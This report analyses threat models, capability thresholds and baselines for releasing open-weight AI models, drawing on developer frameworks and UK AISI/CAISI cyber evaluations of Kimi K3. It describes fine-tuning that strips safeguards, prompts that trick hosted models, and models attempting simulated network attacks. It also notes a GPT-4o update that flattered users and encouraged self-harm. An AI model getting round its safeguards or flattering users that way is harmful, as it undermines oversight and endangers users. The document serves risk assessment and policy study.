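# Threat models and evidence standards for open-weight AI release without agreed capability thresholds

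## What is an open-weight release, and why is there no agreed danger line?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that a developer adjusts during training until the model can give useful answers to questions or turn instructions into working code. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and a person who downloads them needs only the hardware to run them. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that some open-weight models fit on a personal device while others need specialised machines. Most of the capable open-weight models in September 2026 were Chinese, including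 GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

Many commercial systems instead use hosted access. The developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users reach the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behavior. A law firm might do this to get better drafts of contracts. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without a host's permission.

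People often call open-weight models open source, but most developers publish the weights and withhold the training data and code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Licences may forbid certain uses, but enforcement is weak. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite Meta, whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

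### What the developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later that year. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face, and OpenAI had no comparable way to withdraw it. Hosting sites can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it. Developers can therefore reverse a decision to keep weights private, but not a decision to publish them.

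A host can also check who its customers are, watch for abuse and close accounts. None of this works on a model running on someone else's computer. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers also have trouble tracing where open-weight models spread and what people do with them. Open release therefore makes it harder to compile a good record of actual harm, which might help settle what level of capability is too dangerous.

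Many hosted systems use filters, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for signs of harmful use. These run on the host's servers and are not part of the weights. A developer can publish filters too, but users can leave them off. Refusals trained into the model are part of the weights, but fine-tuning can weaken them, sometimes by accident, since even harmless training data can have this effect. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can only make removing them harder. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards.

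Users also trick hosted models into answering with cleverly built prompts, and customers with access to fine-tuning can override refusals, but a host that notices can respond. With open weights, one competent team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for everybody else. This limits the protection that comes from most downloaders lacking both the skill and the motive to do it themselves, and from the substantial computing power needed to modify the largest models.

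### Promises of the form "if X, then Y"

Developers of the most capable models have mostly handled dangerous abilities through conditional promises. They commit to strengthen safeguards before going further, or to withhold release, if tests show that a model has reached a specified level of ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 companies have followed, and the first version of Anthropic's policy required it to pause development if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of the twelve policies by the evaluation group METR, found capability thresholds in nine of them.

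One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model would cross it if it significantly helped people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Crossing it would trigger stricter safeguards, which Anthropic (2026) reports activating for relevant models in May 2025. These include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and the policy also covers protecting the weights against theft.

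Nearly all of those safeguards depend on someone hosting the model. The filters run on a server, and protecting the weights from theft is pointless once the developer has published them. An open-weight developer's promise is therefore close to a yes-or-no decision about publishing, so the exact position of the line matters much more. Meta, which has published many of its models, had a framework like this in 2025. It called for release with mitigations at "moderate" risk and no release at "high" risk.

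In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) state that risk thresholds specific to open-weight models "have not yet been articulated". The source they cite dates from July 2024, but their own text supports the claim for late 2026. They borrow their red lines, the outcomes they treat as unacceptable, from a general framework for advanced AI. They argue that capability thresholds may need to be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because more people can modify the model and use it in more settings, but they do not say how much lower. They recommend a holistic judgement that also weighs how well a society can absorb the harm, so the same model could be acceptable to publish in one year and unacceptable in another.

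### Why agreement is missing

Part of the disagreement is about which harms count. Most company policies concentrate on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research. Google DeepMind adds large-scale manipulation. Cohere, a Canadian developer, includes child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, which most of the others leave out. Yet Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child abuse material. A threshold for mass-casualty weapons does not cover this harm, which is already happening at a far lower level of capability. Developers also disagree about whether to include loss of human control over AI. Tse and colleagues leave it out because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), DeepSeek listed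 it among four areas to test before any open release, in a policy summary that it posted on 3 December 2026 and that had disappeared from its website a day later.

Thresholds differ even within a single category. The table compares four biological or CBRN thresholds from the policies that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compiled in December 2025.

| Policy and level | Who gets the help | What the help is for | Compared with what |
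|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale | A baseline without generative AI |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining CBRN weapons, and deploying them | No baseline in the wording |
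| Meta, first chemical and biological outcome | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Known weapons of medium impact | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario |

These differences can change whether a model crosses a danger line. Suppose that several chatbots now give a novice much better help than anything available in 2021. Each could cross OpenAI's line, but none would cross Meta's, because no single chatbot uniquely enables the scenario.

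The link between test results and harm is just as unsettled. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would bring companies and governments closer to a common view of the risks, but it now says that this mostly did not happen. It found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Biology is its main example. Its models pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that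 existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

A company that hosts its own model can handle doubt about whether it has crossed a danger line fairly easily. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed the line, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway and kept selling access. An open-weight developer does not have this option once the weights are out, so it must either publish despite the doubt or withhold the weights and lose the benefits of publication.

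Better tests would not settle how much risk is acceptable. The company frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits used in aviation and nuclear power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that acceptable levels may vary between regions, and that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to publish. This weakens the case for restraint by any single firm, and is one reason many people prefer to ask about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

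### What openness is good for

A danger line also depends on what society would lose by enforcing it. Open weights let people who could never afford to train a model build on the work of those who can. They can adapt a model to a language its developer ignored, or run it on their own machines to keep patient records or company secrets in-house. Some research into how models work internally requires the weights, which an ordinary API does not provide. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims and let network defenders adapt a model to their own systems. Tse and colleagues add the political benefit that open release spreads the ability to build and govern AI beyond a few rich companies and countries. Open-weight models are also often cheaper, which is what attracts many users.

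Nobody has measured the size of these benefits well. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, so they used estimates from neighbouring fields, such as one that open science brings the European Union €65–95 billion a year. Such figures suggest the benefits could be large, but they don't measure the value of any one release. They also combine benefits that need full publication with benefits that staged release could provide. Under staged release, selected users get access first and the weights follow later, if at all, and vetted researchers can still do much of their work. Only the benefits that need full publication count in favour of it, and the usual estimates give no figure for those. People who care most about concentrated power will rate those benefits highly, while those who care most about rare catastrophes will not, and both can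 have the facts right.

### Deciding without a common line

An alternative to waiting for a shared threshold is to ask each developer for an argument about each release. The argument starts by describing a path to harm, including who might attempt what, the steps involved, and the step at which the model would help. For example, a developer might consider a small criminal group with ordinary programming skills that wants to break into company networks but usually fails because it lacks expertise. Zhang proposes fixing such assumptions before anyone runs a test, much as medical researchers register trial plans in advance, so that nobody can choose a convenient adversary after seeing the results.

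The next step is to state what the model is being compared with, because the group already has search engines, other models and perhaps hired help. The tests then have to fit both the path and the comparison. For open weights, Tse and colleagues want the tests to measure what a well-resourced actor could extract after modifying the model, because the released version's behaviour provides too little evidence of that. Finally, somebody writes down how much risk remains, what the release is expected to bring, who decided, and on what grounds. That person must still say how much remaining risk is too much, but for a particular group, harm and set of results, so that others can dispute the judgement.

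## What does a threat model have to spell out?

A threat model is the developer's written account of the assumptions behind a release decision, and outsiders need it to dispute that decision. It names the harm, the threat actor (the person or group who might attempt it) and the steps between getting the model and causing the harm. It also covers the ability the actor most needs and lacks, the setting in which the model runs, and the defences society already has. Developers have no ready-made template. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most risk-management standards for AI predate general-purpose models and address systems built for narrow tasks.

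Test results are hard to compare when any of these parts is left unstated. Suppose two laboratories test the same model on tasks involved in breaking into company networks, and one allows five attempts at each task while the other allows a hundred. If the model has a one-in-ten chance on each independent attempt, the first laboratory will record success on about 41% of tasks and the second on nearly all of them. Both results are correct, but readers cannot tell which applies unless the laboratories say which attacker they had in mind. Five attempts might suit a criminal in a hurry, and a hundred might suit a patient group with money for computing. The same problem arises if one laboratory assumes a well-defended target and the other a careless one, or if they count different harms. Zhang describes such evaluations as "measuring a delta against a different zero".

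He compares this with the ratings that investors use to judge companies' environmental and social records. Six major agencies each chose their own attributes to measure, and the correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Researchers later had to build a common scheme to find out why the ratings differed.

Stating the assumptions also shows readers what a result leaves out. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities in language models, specifies a "black-box" adversary, who sees only the model's inputs and outputs. It excludes AI agents that work autonomously for long periods, and it does not measure actual harm. People who download weights can also modify them, so a reassuring FUSE result would leave a large question about an open-weight release unanswered.

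### The harm

The harm chosen for a threat model determines which evidence counts. Meta (2025) started with this choice in its first framework, published that February. The company listed catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, rather than dangerous abilities, and worked backwards to the ways people might bring them about, which it called threat scenarios. It reasoned that the outcomes worth preventing change more slowly than models' abilities, which change with each generation.

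The framework had six outcomes, three involving cyberattacks or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons. Each had to meet four conditions:

- Meta could identify a plausible causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- The effects would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Nobody could already achieve the outcome at that scale or cost, or with that kind of actor, using existing tools.
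- The damage would be immediate, or impossible to remedy once under way.

These conditions give a company a short list of harms to test for. They also exclude some harms for reasons other than severity. Synthetic child abuse material fails the third condition because people already produce it with existing models. A harm that builds up slowly and could be partly repaired by society fails the fourth. Meta handles such harms through other safety processes, so a low risk rating under this framework means only that the model seems unlikely to cause one of the listed catastrophes.

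### The actor

In April 2026 Zhang collected every description of a threat actor for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks from the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic, an AI coding company, gave one of the most specific, describing a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work and $1 million of computing. Amazon described its actor for CBRN weapons only as "a non-subject matter expert". Microsoft referred to "low-skilled" attackers in its section on cyber risk without saying what they could do. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor in either area.

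Several of these companies also promise realistic tests. OpenAI, for example, wants its testers to approximate the high end of what threat actors could get from a model. Nobody can check such a promise without knowing how much skill, time and money the actors have. Research papers can be just as vague. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) divides attackers into less-skilled individuals, criminal syndicates and state-sponsored actors, which gives a tester little detail for designing a test.

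Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published nothing of this kind, although they have the least control after release. He proposes describing every actor by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Main basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Achieves things the field had thought impossible | A standard vocabulary for sharing information about cyber threats |
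| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery | Research on how people acquire skills, including practical know-how that texts cannot convey |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people doing everything | An institution of 100 or more | A study of 254 cases from a terrorism database |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, purpose-built facilities | Breaks in access, control and scale, partly from a model of cyber intrusions |
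| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Costs of past attacks, checked against current prices |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Terrorist planning times and the time intruders spend inside networks |

He derived the attributes from themes that recur in four earlier works. Two were reports by the research organisation RAND, one on protecting model weights and one on the biological capabilities of AI agents. The other two were the Cyber Kill Chain, which is the defence company Lockheed Martin's description of cyberattacks, and an analysis of how to deter weapons of mass destruction.

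The evidence for the tiers is uneven. For the money tiers, Zhang drew on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, cost about $69 million in 2026 prices. Cases that expensive are rare, and he calls the top tier preliminary. For the time tiers, only 272 of the 1,360 terrorism cases in his source had usable dates. His cyber data cover only the days between a break-in and its detection, so they omit preparation and depend partly on how alert the victim was. He treats both sets of time data as rough proxies.

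One of Zhang's completed profiles describes a criminal group of five people who want money. They have an informal leader, rented infrastructure and commercially available attack tools. Their budget is between $50,000 and $1 million, and they want results within a week. They can build working systems around an AI model but know little about their targets. Zhang infers that the model would help them most by supplying that knowledge. A suitable test would therefore measure whether the model speeds up research on a target and lets the group use methods that normally require more expertise. The test would run over several sessions, because the group can coordinate but will not wait long.

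Zhang's other example is a lone extremist with graduate training in microbiology, several months to spend and almost no money. This person already has much of the relevant knowledge, so Zhang would test whether a model helps with planning and would recruit participants trained in the field. A policy that classed both actors as "moderately capable" would give testers no reason to treat them differently.

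Zhang wants developers to commit to these profiles as their assumptions before testing, as researchers in medicine and economics do with pre-analysis plans. Each company would include the profiles in its safety policy, and the document it publishes with each new model would explain how the tests matched all six attributes. An independent body would audit both documents and keep a public registry, with dangerous details removed, similar to the American Economic Association's registry of economics trials.

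This order matters, for example, when setting the budget. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when testers let them generate more text. A developer that chose the budget after seeing early results could make a model look safer by keeping the budget small. Fixing the budget in advance prevents that, but a developer can still choose a weak adversary at the outset. Publishing the profile at least lets critics object to that choice.

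### The steps, and the bottleneck among them

An actor usually has to complete several steps in sequence. The Cyber Kill Chain, for example, divides an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. Defenders can stop the attack by blocking any one stage, so a model's help matters most at the stage where the attacker would otherwise fail. Tse and colleagues call the ability needed at that stage a bottleneck capability.

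A model can add much more risk by helping with a plan's bottleneck than by helping with an easy step. Suppose a plan has four steps, and a group has a 90% chance of completing each of the first three but only a 10% chance of completing the last. Its overall chance of success is about 7%. A model that made one of the easy steps certain would raise this to about 8%, while a model that raised the chance of completing the hard step to 50% would raise it to about 36%. A tester who measured only the easy step could therefore record perfect performance from a model that hardly changes the group's chance of success.

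Sometimes the bottleneck is something no model can supply. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the 2025 framework in April 2026, leaves nuclear weapons off its main list. Meta explains that the main obstacle is getting the materials, and that expert information from a model does not remove that obstacle.

In 2025 Meta relied heavily on this kind of reasoning. Each of its threat scenarios covered one essential step toward a catastrophe. If a model did not "uniquely enable" that step, Meta concluded that nobody could use the model to cause the catastrophe, because the step was still a barrier. That inference fails when several models can each enable the step, because the barrier is gone even though no model uniquely enables it. Those models might still have fallen under Meta's separate "high" risk level, which was for models that gave significant uplift (help beyond what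 an actor's other tools provide).

### The setting and society's defences

The same model can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another, so the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) also considers the people, procedures and equipment around the model. It uses a distinction from national security analysis between the threat, the vulnerability the threat could exploit, and the consequence if it succeeds. A skilled attacker, for example, is a serious threat but may achieve little against a network with no exploitable weakness.

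Tse and colleagues combine these considerations in four dimensions, which they use to judge how large a safety margin an open-weight release needs.

**Deployment environment (E)** is the setting in which a model runs, including its users, the local rules and any oversight. A host can control part of this setting, but an open-weight developer has to allow for settings as different as a hospital and an unregulated personal project.

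The **threat source (T)** is whatever could set off the harm, including malicious people, human error, faults in how someone connects the model to other systems, and unwanted behaviour by the model itself.

**Enabling capability (C)** is what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible. For open-weight models, this includes capabilities that fine-tuning can add, so worst-case testing is needed.

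**Societal resilience (R)** is a society's ability to withstand the harm and recover. Examples include companies that screen synthetic DNA orders, better network security and public education about misinformation.

The first three dimensions come from earlier work by Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The laboratory applied them to seven areas of risk in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The fourth requires a developer to consider how much harm other people can absorb as well as how much the model might cause. Under the new framework, a release crosses the limit when E, T and C together "outpace what R can absorb". The result helps determine whether the release falls in the green, yellow or red zone.

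This rule can help organise a judgement, but nobody can calculate an answer from it because its dimensions have no units. It might permit the release of a model that is good at finding software flaws where companies install security fixes within days, and forbid it where they take months. But the weights would reach both places on the same day. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but an open release reaches many societies, and the framework leaves open which one's defences to use as the standard. A developer that used its own country's defences would impose risk on less prepared countries, while one that used the weakest defences anywhere might never publish a capable model.

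Release can also strengthen defences, but Tse and colleagues count this in favour of openness only if defenders adapt faster than open-weight models improve and reach attackers.

The framework sorts malicious users into four tiers, all of which have access to published weights. Ordinary users run a model with ready-made tools and do not modify its weights. Skilled developers can modify the model on a single machine using public software. Professional teams can retrain it more thoroughly and build systems of agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to those of an AI developer.

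The tiers also affect each other. One professional team can strip a model's safeguards for everybody, so an evaluator cannot assume that ordinary users will have only the version the developer released. This complicates Zhang's first attribute, which measures what actors themselves can do with AI. He suggests testing the lowest tier with cleverly worded prompts and reserving fine-tuning for tests of expert actors. For open weights, a more realistic test would give a novice a model that an expert had already modified. The novice would still lack the expert's knowledge, money and equipment, which is a good reason to record those attributes separately.

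### How Meta revised its threat model

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored risk-modelling methodology at 39% in a passage that quotes Meta's 2025 framework. Four months later, Meta published a new version, which its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called more rigorous. The new version still starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to scenarios, but Meta changed much of what comes between the two.

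| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test of the model's role | It would "uniquely enable" a scenario | It could "substantially contribute" to one |
| What a scenario covers | One essential part of the path | The whole path, as far as Meta can simulate it |
| Existing tools used to decide whether a harm is new | All of them | All except general-purpose AI |
| Target in the first cyber outcome | A fully patched network with the best security practices | A network with security typical of its kind |
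| Response to "high" risk | Do not release | Deploy if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" |
| Response to "critical" risk | Stop development | Continue only with sufficient safeguards |

The first four changes make it easier for a model to count as dangerous. The model no longer has to be indispensable, and a scenario is not removed from the list merely because other chatbots can already help with it. The last two changes give Meta more freedom to proceed after it has found a danger.

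How much room this leaves for open release depends on how strictly Meta judges safeguards. Meta assumes that an adversary can only send prompts to a hosted model but can also continue training an open-weight one. No known safeguard reliably survives further training by a determined adversary, so a strict judgment would keep the weights of most "high" risk models private, much as the 2025 rule did. If Meta is lenient, it could publish weights by relying on safeguards that a skilled team would soon remove.

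The new version also commits Meta to some numbers, although in 2025 the company said evaluation methods were too immature for fixed numerical limits on enabling capabilities. Meta now gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta treats it as "high" risk until harder, more realistic tests are complete. Other developers may dispute both figures, but they can repeat the procedure to check the result.

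### Unforeseen paths and false precision

A threat model covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. Meta warns of such "unknown unknowns" in its 2026 framework. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that a complete list of scenarios is especially hard to produce for general-purpose systems, and that analysts must allow for very unlikely but very severe events. The list is longer still for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can give it new tools and training.

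One response is to search more systematically. *The Role of Risk Modeling* recommends methods from established safety engineering. In a fault tree, analysts start with the disaster and work back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. In an event tree, they start with an initial event and trace its possible consequences. Both methods help analysts notice missing branches, but still depend on what the analysts know.

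Meta takes a different approach to loss of human control over AI, a risk it added to its framework in 2026. It looks for protections that many different paths to catastrophe would have to defeat, instead of trying to list every catastrophe that might follow. This reduces the need to predict the final harm. Meta currently tests two such protections, the ability to evaluate a system before deployment and the ability to monitor it in operation. Open-weight developers give up the second when they publish a model's weights, so the approach is less useful to them than to developers who host their models.

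Another response is to revise the threat model regularly. Meta holds workshops with experts to look for new scenarios, and Tse and colleagues intend to add risks to their list as evidence appears. For open weights, a revision can inform the next release and warn defenders, but it comes too late for copies people already have. An open-weight developer therefore has more reason than a host to leave a margin for paths it has missed.

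Adding detail can make a description look better supported than it is. Zhang's matrix allows 12,500 combinations of tiers, but his own two examples do not fit their codes exactly. He describes the criminal group's skill with AI as intermediate but codes it as "advanced". He describes the lone extremist as having little experience beyond basic consumer interfaces, but the code is for someone who can run and control their own copy of a model. This mismatch matters for an open-weight release because it changes whether the extremist could use the weights unaided. Zhang checked the taxonomy against thirteen published criteria himself, but he did not test whether two evaluators would assign the same actor to the same tiers.

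Numbers for the steps can mislead in the same way. In the four-step example above, the group had a 10% chance of completing the hardest step. If experts could say only that this chance was between 2% and 30%, the whole plan's chance of success would range from about 1.5% to 22%. Reporting only 7% would hide most of that uncertainty.

Zhang replies that the taxonomy does not require anyone to agree on a single adversary, and that evaluators can enter a range of tiers when they are unsure. *The Role of Risk Modeling* recommends building scenarios and estimates together, so that each number applies to a particular step in the causal chain. Tse and colleagues avoid the problem by making one overall judgement without scoring each dimension, but this makes it harder for outsiders to find the source of a disagreement. Giving a range for each named step seems the better choice, since a critic could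 then see that most of the uncertainty in the four-step plan comes from the last step, and that better evidence about the other three would barely change the answer.

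## What should a new release be compared with?

In the four-step plan above, a new model raised the group's chance of success from about 7% to about 36% by helping with the hardest step. The 7% depended on which tools the group already had. If the group could already download another model that gave it a 45% chance at that step, its chance of success would have been about 33% before the release, and the new model would add less than four percentage points.

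The marginal risk of a release therefore depends on the baseline, meaning the situation the release is compared with. Other industries make similar comparisons. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that European transport regulation includes a principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than existing ones. In the debate over open weights, the idea comes mainly from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024).

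### Six steps and two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues ask how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They adapt threat modelling from computer security into six steps and apply them to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
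| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools for this | People used Photoshop and face-swapping tools, and made over 100,000 images with one Telegram bot |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same automated tools | Platforms remove known images, but the software is already widespread |
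| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Open models can depict a chosen person and need little skill, and real cases exist |
| Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use AI too, and know their own systems better | Nobody can contain models that run on a laptop, but authorities can act against specially tailored models and shared images |
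| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep the better tools and invest in using them | Safeguards on future models will not affect those already released |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low for finding software flaws and considerable for making sexual images of real people. Attackers looking for flaws already had good tools, and defenders could use the same ones. The image models gave unskilled people an ability they had lacked. Hosting the models instead of releasing their weights would also have helped more with the images, because a host can block such images but has trouble telling whether someone looking for a flaw wants to exploit it or repair it.

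The low rating for software flaws may no longer hold. It was based on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two closed models that showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. Anyone relying on the 2024 conclusion would have to repeat at least the last three steps with current models.

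Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps. Six were incomplete, and four gave no evidence of marginal risk. Hazell's 2023 study of personalised scam emails, for example, did not cover existing defences, although email filters can catch such messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Gopal and colleagues at MIT found in 2023 that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues call the MIT study "a cautionary tale" in a summary of the same title in the newsletter AI Snake Oil.

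The earlier studies could still be right, but because of these gaps they could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk. The gaps also do not show that the increase was small. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to information for a biological attack, compared with the internet. Those studies tested models far weaker than the ones developers publish now.

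Since 2024, the idea of marginal risk has spread faster than efforts to measure it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists heightened marginal risk among the reasons to include a danger in a company's safety framework. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI compared a deliberately modified version with other open and closed models, and government institutes now publish their own comparisons. Yet Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

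A complete comparison would still not settle whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues say that their steps don't include a way to weigh the added risk against the added benefit, or to count what society loses when a developer withholds a model.

### One model, three baselines

The Chinese company Moonshot AI opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Between those dates, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). How capable the model looks in their results depends on the baseline.

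Kimi K3 looks least risky when compared with the best closed models. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, of 41 tasks about exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, complete control over what the target program runs. The best models did so on an average of 20 tasks. By this measure, publishing Kimi K3's weights added no cyber ability that didn't already exist.

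Kimi K3 was a clear advance over existing open models. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June, reached only step 11 in the simulated attack. It scored 24% on the software tasks, while Kimi K3 scored 32%.

The third baseline is the web and ordinary software, without any AI. AISI and CAISI did not test people working that way. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack by itself in one of ten attempts. For someone with no expertise and no other model, that could be a large gain, at least against a small, weakly defended network with no active defenders, like the simulated one.

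The evaluators also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the test scores overstate how much help a hosted model gives an attacker who cannot get past them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A developer that uses a closed model's full ability as its baseline will therefore understate what its own release adds. Hosting may not block all misuse, however, and Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to examine how well a host's defences work before they treat hosted release as the safer option.

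The right baseline depends on the decision. A company choosing between hosting a model and publishing its weights should compare those two options for the same model. A government considering a ban on open release at home needs to know what people could still download from abroad. Measuring how much risk AI has added since, say, 2023 requires a baseline fixed at that date. Williams and colleagues also list human performance and the company's own previous model as possible baselines.

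Developers often leave unclear what they compare a new release with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) reviewed their safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether the baseline includes AI models that are already available.

A substitute also has to be usable by the actor. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. A state agency can get those, but a lone criminal probably cannot, so a smaller model with the same ability could add a lot of risk even though Kimi K3 is already public. A threat model's tiers for money and equipment show which existing models belong in a particular actor's baseline.

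### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. It matched each open model with the closed model that performed most like it and counted the months between their release dates.

The two ends of the range come from different tests. One was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. The other test used longer simulated attacks, including the 32-step one. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on that test, a lag of just under seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

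AISI gives several limits:

- The estimate covers cyber capabilities only.
- The longer attacks are weaker evidence than the short tasks, because there were only a few of them.
- The testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they probably underestimated them slightly.
- The result does not predict whether open models will soon match the jumps that AISI saw in closed models in April 2026.

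Other estimates are similar. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks and with a model from December 2025 on overall abilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the general gap at four to eight months.

A release can add risk without adding any new ability if it makes an existing ability cheaper to use. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Claude cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek cost $0.28. At those prices, an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the open model, although AISI warns that real computing costs may differ from the advertised ones.

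The lag is a rough estimate of how long defenders have before abilities that now exist only behind a host's safeguards become available without them. It does not measure how much time one developer gains by withholding a model. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 private, a stronger open model, Kimi K3, would still have arrived by the end of July, assuming Moonshot kept to its plans. Withholding GLM-5.2 would therefore have delayed open access to that level of cyber ability by only weeks, at least for people with the hardware to run Kimi K3.

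### Who has to wait when a developer withholds the weights

Withholding a model would delay some people longer than others. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal weights, train their own model on a hosted model's answers, or buy access through intermediaries. Defenders with few resources often lack these options. Opportunists would misuse a model if it were easy to get, but will not go to much trouble to get one.

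Suppose a developer withholds a model, and each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant average rate, λ, per year. The chance that a group has one by time t is then 1 − e^(−λt). If the developer publishes instead, everyone has the model at once, so the chance rises to 1. The difference between the two is e^(−λt). Commey multiplies this by q, the usefulness of the model to that group, to get what release adds for the group by time t:

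q × e^(−λt)

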